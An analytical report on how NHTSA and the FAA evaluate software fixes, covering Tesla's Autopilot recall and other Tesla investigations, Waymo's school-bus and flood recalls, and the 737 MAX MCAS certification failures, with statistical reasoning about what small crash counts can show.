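Only 23,728 cars remained. Tesla reported that none of the recalled cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of two million cars built over eleven years. Many of the remaining cars may therefore no longer be on the road, and the true coverage is probably higher than the reports suggest.

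A high completion rate is still weak evidence of how many drivers got the full remedy, because a car counts as fixed once the software is installed, even if its owner never turns on the single-pull option. Replacing a recalled airbag all but fixes the defect. The Autopilot update also had to change what two million drivers did with their eyes and hands, which the quarterly figures don't measure.

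### Why NHTSA opened a recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on the same day that it closed EA22002. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes. They were of the same three types as before, in almost the same proportions.

| Crash type | EA22002 | Share | Cars with the update | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
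| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 45% | 9 | 45% |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 31% | 6 | 30% |
| Driver accidentally turned off Autosteer | 111 | 24% | 5 | 25% |
| Total | 467 | | 20 | |

Twenty crashes are too few to rule out that the update prevented one type of crash much better than the others, which should have lowered that type's share. Suppose the update had halved the crashes from accidental overrides and done nothing else. On average, between two and three of the next 20 crashes would then be overrides, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of five or more. An update that halved every type of crash would not change the proportions at all.

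NHTSA's own tests gave it a more direct reason for concern. At its research center in Ohio, staff covered the cabin camera and found no difference between when the sequence of warnings began before the update and when it began after. This finding applied only to cars whose camera was blocked, but some press accounts described a broader failure. Fortune (2024), for example, reported that investigators could not tell the old warnings from the new. The finding still matters because a driver who wants to defeat the system will try to block the camera first.

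NHTSA also asked why part of the remedy was optional, and why Tesla had left out of the recall the hydroplaning update and another meant to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic must turn. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. For each update, it asked how many crashes Tesla had expected to prevent, how many it had prevented, and whether the company intended to file a recall. These questions put Tesla in the same difficulty as those about the emergency-light update in 2021.

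Almost five months after the update went out, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had calculated a predicted effect on crashes for each part of the remedy, and how it had validated each part's design, including any tests with human participants. A spokeswoman told Krisher that the agency's test cars had received the software only a few days before December 19, 2023, by which time customers were already receiving it.

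### Road tests by outsiders

Journalists and consumer groups began testing sooner. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, drove his own Model Y before and after the update. On one secondary road, the car let him keep his hands off the wheel for 75 seconds before the update and 60 seconds after it, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023). He could still turn on Autosteer on San Francisco streets it was not designed for, and it drove through stop signs that the car displayed on its screen. When he put a sticker over the cabin camera, Autosteer still started, though the car warned him more often to keep his hands on the wheel.

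This was one driver in one car, and traffic or the curve of the lane might partly explain a difference of 15 seconds on one road. Fowler's drive is much better evidence of what the update failed to block. If the remedy was meant to keep Autosteer off city streets, one successful attempt to use it in San Francisco is enough to show that it did not.

Consumer Reports got similar results with its own cars. Kelly Funkhouser, who oversees its vehicle technology work, used Autopilot in an updated Model S on roads that were not controlled-access highways. She told Krisher that the rest of the remedy was difficult to test because Tesla had been vague about what it was changing. Jalopnik reported that the organization also found that a driver could cover the camera entirely and still use Autopilot on every type of road without a warning, and that the new strike system was not reliable enough to encourage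 safer driving.

It had found the same weakness before the recall. In an earlier comparison, its testers covered the camera in a Model Y and a Model S and used Autopilot. As long as they kept their hands on the wheel, they saw no warnings, whether or not they were looking at the road. Only the systems from General Motors and Ford passed that test, according to InsideEVs. Together with NHTSA's tests in Ohio, these results make it fairly clear that Tesla's fix left the problem of covered cameras largely unsolved. The tests did not measure how many drivers cover the camera. The update may have helped drivers who leave it uncovered. Tesla's release notes said the camera could detect inattention and trigger alerts, though the recall report had not mentioned any greater use of it.

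NHTSA's communications director said that consumers should never use public roads to test vehicle technology. CleanTechnica quoted Fowler's answer that every driver using the updated Autopilot was already testing it.

### What the critics wanted

Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". He told Fortune that the recall had done little about Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify the agency. He had already noted that older Teslas have no cabin camera, and that the cameras in newer ones work poorly at night compared with those in Ford and General Motors cars. If he is right, part of the problem is hardware, which an over-the-air update cannot replace.

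Cummings expected the new warnings to deter a small number of drivers from abusing the system. She thought the problem would persist until Tesla restricted where Autopilot works and improved its ability to detect obstacles. She was due to testify against Tesla in a Florida lawsuit at the time, which is a reason to check her claims against other evidence, but the road tests support her point about where Autopilot works.

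Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, also had doubts. Her agency, which can only make recommendations, had investigated two fatal Florida crashes in which neither Autopilot nor the driver detected a truck crossing the road. She told Krisher that sensing torque on the wheel had not been enough to keep those drivers attentive.

Tesla has a reasonable defense. No update can stop every crash in a fleet of two million cars, so some crashes after the recall do not show that it failed. Tesla's cars also report some crashes to the company wirelessly, while most of the rivals that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report them, so a simple count could make Tesla look worse just because it learns of more crashes. NHTSA accepted that it could not simply compare the totals, although it did not think wireless reporting explained the whole difference. It relied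 instead on how the crashes had happened.

### What 20 crashes can and cannot prove

To judge the update from crashes, NHTSA needs to know how many would have happened without it. That expected number is the old crash rate per mile multiplied by the miles that people drove on Autopilot with the new software. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events such as these with the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, the chance of seeing 20 crashes or fewer is

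P(X ≤ 20) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to k = 20.

What a count of 20 crashes shows about the update depends on how many crashes the mileage would have led us to expect without it. If 30 were expected, a useless update would produce 20 or fewer only about 3.5 percent of the time, so the count would be fairly good evidence that the update worked. If 25 were expected, a useless update would produce 20 or fewer about 18.5 percent of the time, so the count would be weak evidence. If only 15 were expected, the update would look harmful, but chance alone would produce 20 or more about 12 percent of the time.

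In EA22002, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three types in the year or so to August 2023, or about 17 a month. The query opened about four and a half months after Tesla began sending out the update. At the old pace, updated cars would have had roughly 75 crashes in that time if every car had been updated on the first day, and fewer than 40 if on average only half had been. NHTSA's preliminary count of 20 is well below either figure, which would suggest a large improvement, but it may not yet include every crash. Neither critics nor defenders of the recall have the denominator they would need to treat the 20 crashes as proof of failure or success.

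NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage from December 12, 2023, split into miles on Autopilot with the remedy, miles on Autopilot without it, and miles with Autopilot off. It requested separate figures for each model, model year and hardware version. This breakdown is important because Tesla did not update cars in random order. Cars with cabin cameras came before those without, so a simple comparison of updated cars with cars still waiting for the update would mix the effect of the software with that of the cameras. With weekly figures, analysts can follow cars of the same type as they receive the update. They can also account for the seasons. The update started going out in December, when roads are more often slippery, so a count that ran into summer would make it look more effective than it was.

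Even with good mileage data, a comparison of crash rates before and after the update would depend on which crashes Tesla finds out about. A car can report a crash wirelessly only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives such data when an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report, according to NHTSA. The comparison would still be fair if Tesla missed the same fraction of crashes before and after the update, but that fraction may have changed. In August, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla. The company blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were, and a new patch is judged on those months.

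Someone also has to read each case to find out what caused the crash. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, which is a sensible rule for collecting cases but doesn't establish their cause. In Texas, a Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The safety board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Because the driver had overridden the system, better alerts might have made no difference.

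Autopilot's role in a crash can also go unreported. In April 2025 a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri and hit a guardrail, killing its 64-year-old driver. Neither the police nor the local press mentioned driver assistance. In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla stated that its system had been engaged and that the car had been going 73 miles per hour. Tesla had redacted its account of the crash, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car warned the driver or whether the recall should have prevented this sort of crash.

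### The query in late 2026

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on July 1, 2024. The company could ask the agency to keep them confidential as business information, so the mileage figures may never become public. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced no end to the recall query, which had been open for more than 31 months, longer than the original investigation ran before the recall.

A shortage of crashes is unlikely to be the reason. If the old rate per mile were known, NHTSA would need enough driving to expect about 145 crashes at that rate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction, using the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm. At the pace of 2022 and 2023, the recalled cars would have reached that number in eight or nine months. NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of warnings and suspensions, which are more frequent than crashes and would show within weeks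 whether drivers were behaving differently, though not whether they were crashing less.

The comparison gets harder as time passes. NHTSA's request covered Autopilot but excluded Full Self-Driving (FSD), so when an owner starts paying for FSD, their miles drop out of the data. If the most enthusiastic users of automation are the first to switch, the drivers who remain on Autopilot in 2026 will differ from those who crashed in 2022, and their crash rate could change even if the remedy had no effect.

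## How NHTSA has judged later software fixes

While the recall query into Autopilot stayed open, NHTSA ruled on several other software fixes. In the first half of 2026 it closed three investigations of Tesla after the company changed its code, and escalated a fourth. In November it began asking whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had corrected how its cars behave around school buses. NHTSA has no published standard for a successful software fix, so its rulings are the best guide to the standard it applies.

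| Fault | Vehicles | Known harm | Update and what followed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: unexpected braking | 695,000 | No crashes | Two updates in early 2022; 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025, 3 in early 2026 | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| Tesla: Actually Smart Summon | About 2.6 million | Low-speed collisions | Six updates | Closed April 2026 |
| Tesla: loss of power steering | 376,241 | No crashes known to Tesla | Update from October 2023, recall in February 2025 | Closed June 2026 |
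| Tesla: FSD in glare, fog and dust | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one death | An update that might have affected three of the nine crashes | Upgraded to engineering analysis, March 2026 |
| Waymo: passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | No collisions | All cars updated by November 17, 2025; most of the incidents NHTSA counted came later | Recall query, November 2026 |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | Risk of losing control | Driving restricted the same day, before a permanent fix existed | Recall filed May 2026 |

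### Three closed investigations of Tesla

In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its driver-assistance system and relying on cameras alone. That November, a growing number of owners complained that their cars slowed suddenly on open highways, a fault that became known as phantom braking. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on June 29, 2026, describes a typical episode. With cruise control, Autopilot or FSD switched on, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The car did not stop completely or leave its lane.

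In February and March 2022, within weeks of the investigation opening, Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA closed the case four years later, citing the absence of collisions, the fall in reports and a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

The evidence on severity is strong. After removing duplicates, NHTSA had 25,900 incidents reported by owners and Tesla, and none was a crash. If each incident had the same independent chance *p* of causing a crash, the chance of seeing no crashes would be (1 − *p*)^25,900, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 1 in 8,600. This assumes that a crash would have appeared in the data. A driver who braked for a shadow and was hit from behind might have told only an insurer, but many such crashes would have to be missing to change the conclusion.

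The evidence that the two updates worked is weaker. The closing document gives yearly figures only from 2024, omitting 2022 and 2023, the years that would best show whether reports fell after the new software was released. NHTSA received a total of 1,182 complaints from owners. If the yearly figures count those complaints, about 800 arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023. Many of these owners may have been describing older episodes, because NHTSA noticed that complaints coincided with publicity, including news of its own investigation. A later drop in complaints could therefore reflect fading publicity. It could also reflect owners getting used to the braking or selling their cars, or the many other software releases installed on the cars they kept.

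The document's listed reviewer is Gregory Magno, who wrote the 2021 letter to Tesla about updates without recalls. Closing the braking case without a recall is consistent with the rule in that letter if the risk was never unreasonable, but NHTSA did not conclude that. It wrote that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature drives an empty car across a parking lot to its owner, who watches from a distance and can stop it by releasing a button on a phone. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025 after cars hit posts and parked vehicles, and closed it in April 2026, by which time Tesla had released six updates. The car moves at walking pace, so the likely damage is a dented bumper, and that makes repeated patching easier to defend than it would be on a highway. The six updates suggest that the first did not fully fix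 the problem, although some may have addressed faults found later.

In the power steering case, the cause was known. Excess voltage could damage a circuit board that controls the steering motor in some 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The car could then lose power assistance after coming to a stop, making the wheel much harder to turn. Tesla began distributing software to prevent the damage in October 2023 but did not file a recall until February 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026.

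Although the recall came long after the fix, it gave Tesla a legal duty to owners whose cars still had the old software. The update could only protect a board that still worked, since software can't repair burnt-out electronics. Most important for judging the fix, engineers could name the part that failed and explain why the new code would protect it, so they didn't have to rely on a drop in complaints, as NHTSA largely did with phantom braking.

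### FSD when the cameras cannot see

Tesla's switch to cameras also led to the case in which NHTSA has most openly doubted an update. Low sun, fog or dust can keep a camera from detecting a car ahead. When Tesla gave up radar, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognize when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. When the agency upgraded the case on March 18, 2026, it included nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle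 ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the duty to report the crash was connected to the update.

Tesla then analyzed what would have happened if the nine cars had been running the update, and concluded that it might have affected three of the crashes. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts to it. Because nine crashes are a small sample, the result is statistically compatible with an update that affects as few as 7 percent of such crashes or as many as 70 percent. Even if the update had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened.

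NHTSA therefore widened the case from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for analysis. It said its concerns covered the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Almost 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it, information that a recall would have put on record.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla to fill these gaps. Tesla had to state how much it had expected each change to the system to reduce crashes and how much each change actually did. If it did not intend to file a recall, it had to give its technical or legal reasons, as Magno had asked it to do over the emergency-light update almost five years earlier. NHTSA also requested monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, the same kind of denominator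 it had sought for the Autopilot recall. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, and it faced fines of up to $139 million if it failed to respond properly.

Some of NHTSA's questions concern updates that may have made things worse. In 2024 Tesla changed the color of the warning that FSD was degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked what studies or tests Tesla based this decision on. It also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of cameras and to later design changes.

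NHTSA also asked Tesla for every FSD release since April 2023 that had reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, with pre-release counts of correct detections, false alarms and missed hazards. These counts matter for phantom braking because engineers can stop a car from braking for shadows by requiring more evidence of a hazard, but the car may then ignore a truck in the fog. Nothing in NHTSA's account of the 2022 braking updates suggests that they caused cars to miss real obstacles. But complaints about false braking would fall whether the software had become more accurate or only more reluctant to brake. Telling the difference requires a count of missed hazards, which can't be drawn from complaints because drivers don't report hazards that neither they nor the car noticed.

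NHTSA is also examining what drivers expect of the system. Its letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to someone who had shared a video and said the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. An owner who believes him has less reason to take over when visibility drops, which undermines a remedy that consists mainly of a warning.

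NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, PE25012, in October 2025 after reports that cars on FSD had run red lights or driven into the wrong lane. At the start it had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December it knew of at least 80 violations, and it later gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to answer its questions. Several of the early red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla took action to correct the behavior there. Anyone could check that fix by driving through the intersection, but it is little evidence of how FSD handles the thousands of other intersections with traffic signals.

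### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's school bus recall is a cleaner test than Tesla's of whether a software fix works. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so there is no driver to step in or take the blame. Waymo also owns all of them, so it avoids most of the difficulties Tesla had in getting owners to adopt its remedy.

US law varies by state, but drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus is ready to leave. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, past children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been other incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

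The cause was an earlier update. Waymo's software had long included a feature that moved its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and have it drive on to make room. The failure appeared only when the new prediction software and the older feature worked together. Regression testing is meant to catch such failures, but Waymo had distributed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known incident followed within days.

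Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On October 30 a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release, and Waymo installed the fix on every affected car between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo reported "successful validation" before distribution but did not describe the validation in the recall report.

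On November 5 Waymo had also assured the Austin school district in Texas that it had updated the software. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the district's lawyers, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

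Those five violations were poor evidence that the fix had failed, because some cars did not receive the software until November 17. According to the recall report, the last citation that Waymo linked to the fault was from November 14. It is more worrying that Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, when Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Some violations may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew of, but if others had a different cause, fixing this fault could not have prevented them.

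In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA on November 24 to ask whether it had stopped driving during school hours. Waymo was still driving during those hours. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said when it announced the recall on December 5 that it would keep operating and that its cars now handled situations involving school buses better than human drivers. It filed the recall report on December 10, more than three weeks after updating the last car.

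In December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transportation director in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). By mid-January Austin had counted 24 violations, five more than eight weeks earlier. Excluding the holidays, that is about one per school week, down from an average of 1.5 a week in the autumn. A Waymo spokesperson fairly claimed "material improvement" in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, but the district wanted no violations.

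A correction to the car's priorities could not have prevented one of the January violations, because the software stopped the car correctly and a human sent it on. On January 12 a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already asked, the previous December, how Waymo used remote assistants to decide whether a car could pass a bus.

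Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's cars account for very few of them. These counts don't show who drives better, because human drivers also travel far more miles in Austin than Waymo does. A school official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, but "The Waymos were not learning". A software fleet should be easier to correct than human drivers, because engineers can apply a lesson from one violation to every car at once. But if the engineers diagnose a mistake only in part, every car will repeat it.

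### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and why incidents had continued. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaced the earlier investigation. According to the opening document, "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

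A majority is hard to interpret without the total or the dates. Waymo's cars ran the faulty software for about two months before the update reached all of them, and NHTSA had a much longer period afterward to find incidents. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 21 in the 24 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by 65 percent. If the fleet also grew, the rate per car would have fallen further.

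But Waymo had promised more than a lower rate. The update was supposed to ensure that cars slowed down and stayed stationary, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Each time a car has failed to stay behind the stop arm since then, the whole system, including the remote assistants, has failed to do what the recall was for. NHTSA can use its query to sort these failures by cause. The remedy was defective if they share the old cause, but if they have new causes, Waymo fixed the problem it had diagnosed and its diagnosis was too narrow.

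Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging in Austin, where the district has put cameras on all 519 of its buses, but elsewhere a car can pass a bus unrecorded. Schools also close for much of the summer. Waymo's claim implies that it kept receiving citations for up to four months after updating every car.

### Restricting the cars before the fix is ready

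Waymo handled flooded roads in a different order, restricting where and when its cars could drive before it had a permanent remedy. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but did not stop it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It decided on a recall four days later, and was still developing that remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on May 6.

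Waymo's restriction was a cautious interim measure. Cars that stayed away from flooded roads did not need new software to handle them, and engineers had time to write and test a proper correction. Waymo could impose the restriction within hours because it operates the cars itself. To limit where Autopilot could be used, as its critics wanted, Tesla would have had to take a feature away from owners who had paid for it.

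Waymo could also have restricted its cars around school buses, and the district had specified the hours. Cost explains much of why it didn't. Keeping taxis off a few flood-prone roads during storms loses little business, while taking them off the streets for more than eight hours every school day would lose a lot. A smaller restriction might have been possible, such as avoiding streets on bus routes at pickup times, but Waymo would have needed the district's routes and up-to-date schedules.

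About a month after the flood recall, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo again restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for a similar problem in which cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Both covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

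Days before those recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy for it. California could act this quickly because a driverless service needs the state's permission to operate, a power closer to the FAA's over airlines than to anything in a federal recall.

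### The working test and its weaknesses

NHTSA's rulings suggest that it weighs how badly a fault could hurt someone against how often it occurs, and then looks at whether reports fell after the update. Phantom braking was very common, but it had hurt nobody in 25,900 incidents, and reports had almost stopped. The visibility crashes were few, but one person had died, and Tesla thought the update might have made a difference in only a third of them. No Waymo car had hit a child beside a stopped school bus, but NHTSA acted because such a collision could easily be fatal and the incidents had continued. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, because it lets engineers fix minor faults without years of argument and keeps investigators working on faults that could kill someone.

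The trend after an update is the weakest part of the test, especially for rare and deadly faults. If a fault kills one person every two years on average, there is a 61 percent chance that a given year will pass without a death even without a fix. A year without deaths after the patch would therefore be very little evidence that the patch worked. NHTSA can address this by also counting milder events that share a cause with the fatal ones, such as late warnings in fog, but only if the manufacturer records them.

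The records are often poor. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Uneven labeling, like Tesla's late crash reports, can distort a comparison of crashes before and after an update. Companies can also keep counts and crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders cannot check NHTSA's reading of the trend. For example, the public knows that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo's fix, but not how many incidents there were.

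NHTSA could make its trends more convincing by comparing complaints about phantom braking with complaints from the same cars about things the updates did not change, such as door handles or touchscreens. If owners had just lost interest in complaining, both kinds of complaint should have fallen. The software would be a much more likely explanation if only the braking complaints fell. The agency already has these complaints, but its closing document mentions no such comparison.

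NHTSA can also return to an issue after closing a case. It closed its first Autopilot investigation and opened another in 2021, and it could do the same with phantom braking. A manufacturer can still truthfully tell customers that the government looked into a problem and took no action, which sounds as if the agency cleared the product.

The test is also slow. NHTSA took 52 months to close the braking case, although Tesla had released the relevant updates in the first two months. By June 2026, Tesla had replaced that software many times, so owners could learn very little from the ruling about the software in their cars.

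## Why the 737 MAX kept flying while the first fix was written

Waymo kept its cars off flood-prone roads while its engineers worked on new software. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA could have taken a similar precaution by grounding the 737 MAX until Boeing corrected MCAS. Instead, it gave pilots a procedure and let airlines keep flying. Whether that was reasonable depends on what MCAS did when its sensor failed, how much of this the FAA understood, and how well it estimated the risk of waiting.

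### How one false reading could cause a dive

The original MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used one at a time and could not check a false reading against the other sensor before pushing the nose down.

Boeing described what could happen next in slides dated November 15, 2018, for its safety review board, which the U.S. House of Representatives later published in a hearing record. The pilot could override MCAS with a thumb switch that moves the stabilizer electrically. But using the switch also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot's last correction. The pilot could keep the aircraft level by fully reversing each movement, but partial corrections left a little less control each time, until even pulling hard on the control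 column could not hold the nose up.

The same faulty reading could set off other warnings. Boeing's slides mention heavier forces on the control column, a message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and a shaking column, which normally warns of a stall. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to recognize the stabilizer as the main problem, cut off its electric motor with switches between the seats, and adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

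Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. It first designed the software for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. The limit on stabilizer movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification. In the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the JATR chairman described how MCAS changed from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

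Figures from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, show how much the higher limit mattered. In level flight the stabilizer sits at about 5 units on the trim scale, where a unit is roughly a degree and zero is fully nose-down. MCAS would have needed nine uncorrected activations to move it to zero at the original limit, but only two at the new one. A pilot has to turn the trim wheel 15 times by hand to move the stabilizer one unit, so undoing one full activation at the new limit takes more than 37 turns.

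The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics replaced one of the aircraft's sensors with one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, but the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut off the electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. A different crew flew the aircraft the following morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times on that flight, according to Transportation Department inspector general findings reported in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections before the aircraft dived into the sea.

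On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, one sensor jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the other showed about 15. This crew did cut off the electric motor, but could not move the wheel by hand. They had left the engines at takeoff power, and at high speed the force of the air on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn. The flight data indicate that they switched the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and they could not recover.

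### What certification missed

Aircraft engineers rate each failure by how badly it could end, and the rating determines how reliable the equipment must be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", well short of catastrophic. It checked this rating in a simulator by moving the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, which caused no serious handling difficulty. According to SCSC, a major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single device can usually meet that limit. The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to analyze in more detail what would happen if a single part, such as the sensor, failed.

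A catastrophic rating would have ruled out this design, because the FAA requires that an aircraft be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure. The hazard rating was therefore the critical mistake, and it was based on an earlier version of MCAS that could move the stabilizer about a quarter as far as the final version.

Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after changing MCAS's limit during flight tests, because it had decided that the change did not require a new analysis. It explained this to the FAA on December 17, 2018, in a presentation quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One of Boeing's hazard tables still showed the old limits. Its engineers had identified false sensor data as a possible failure but had not analyzed it, "per Engineering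 judgment". They had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. That is true if the pilot completely reverses every movement, which the Lion Air crew failed to do.

The rating also depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance indicated that a pilot should recognize a runaway stabilizer and respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee that it could find no record of informing the FAA. One slow response does not establish how often airline pilots would fail, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially since a test pilot should be better prepared than most.

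Boeing also assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately act to relieve heavy forces on the column. JATR found that the accident crews had not acted as assumed, and questioned whether certification takes enough account of startled pilots facing several alarms at once.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch these errors. JATR concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Few people at the agency knew about the change apart from the FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016, according to the inspector general's findings in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*. Boeing mentioned the change in briefings but played down its importance. It also removed MCAS from the draft manual for crews, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training could not properly judge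 what pilots needed to learn.

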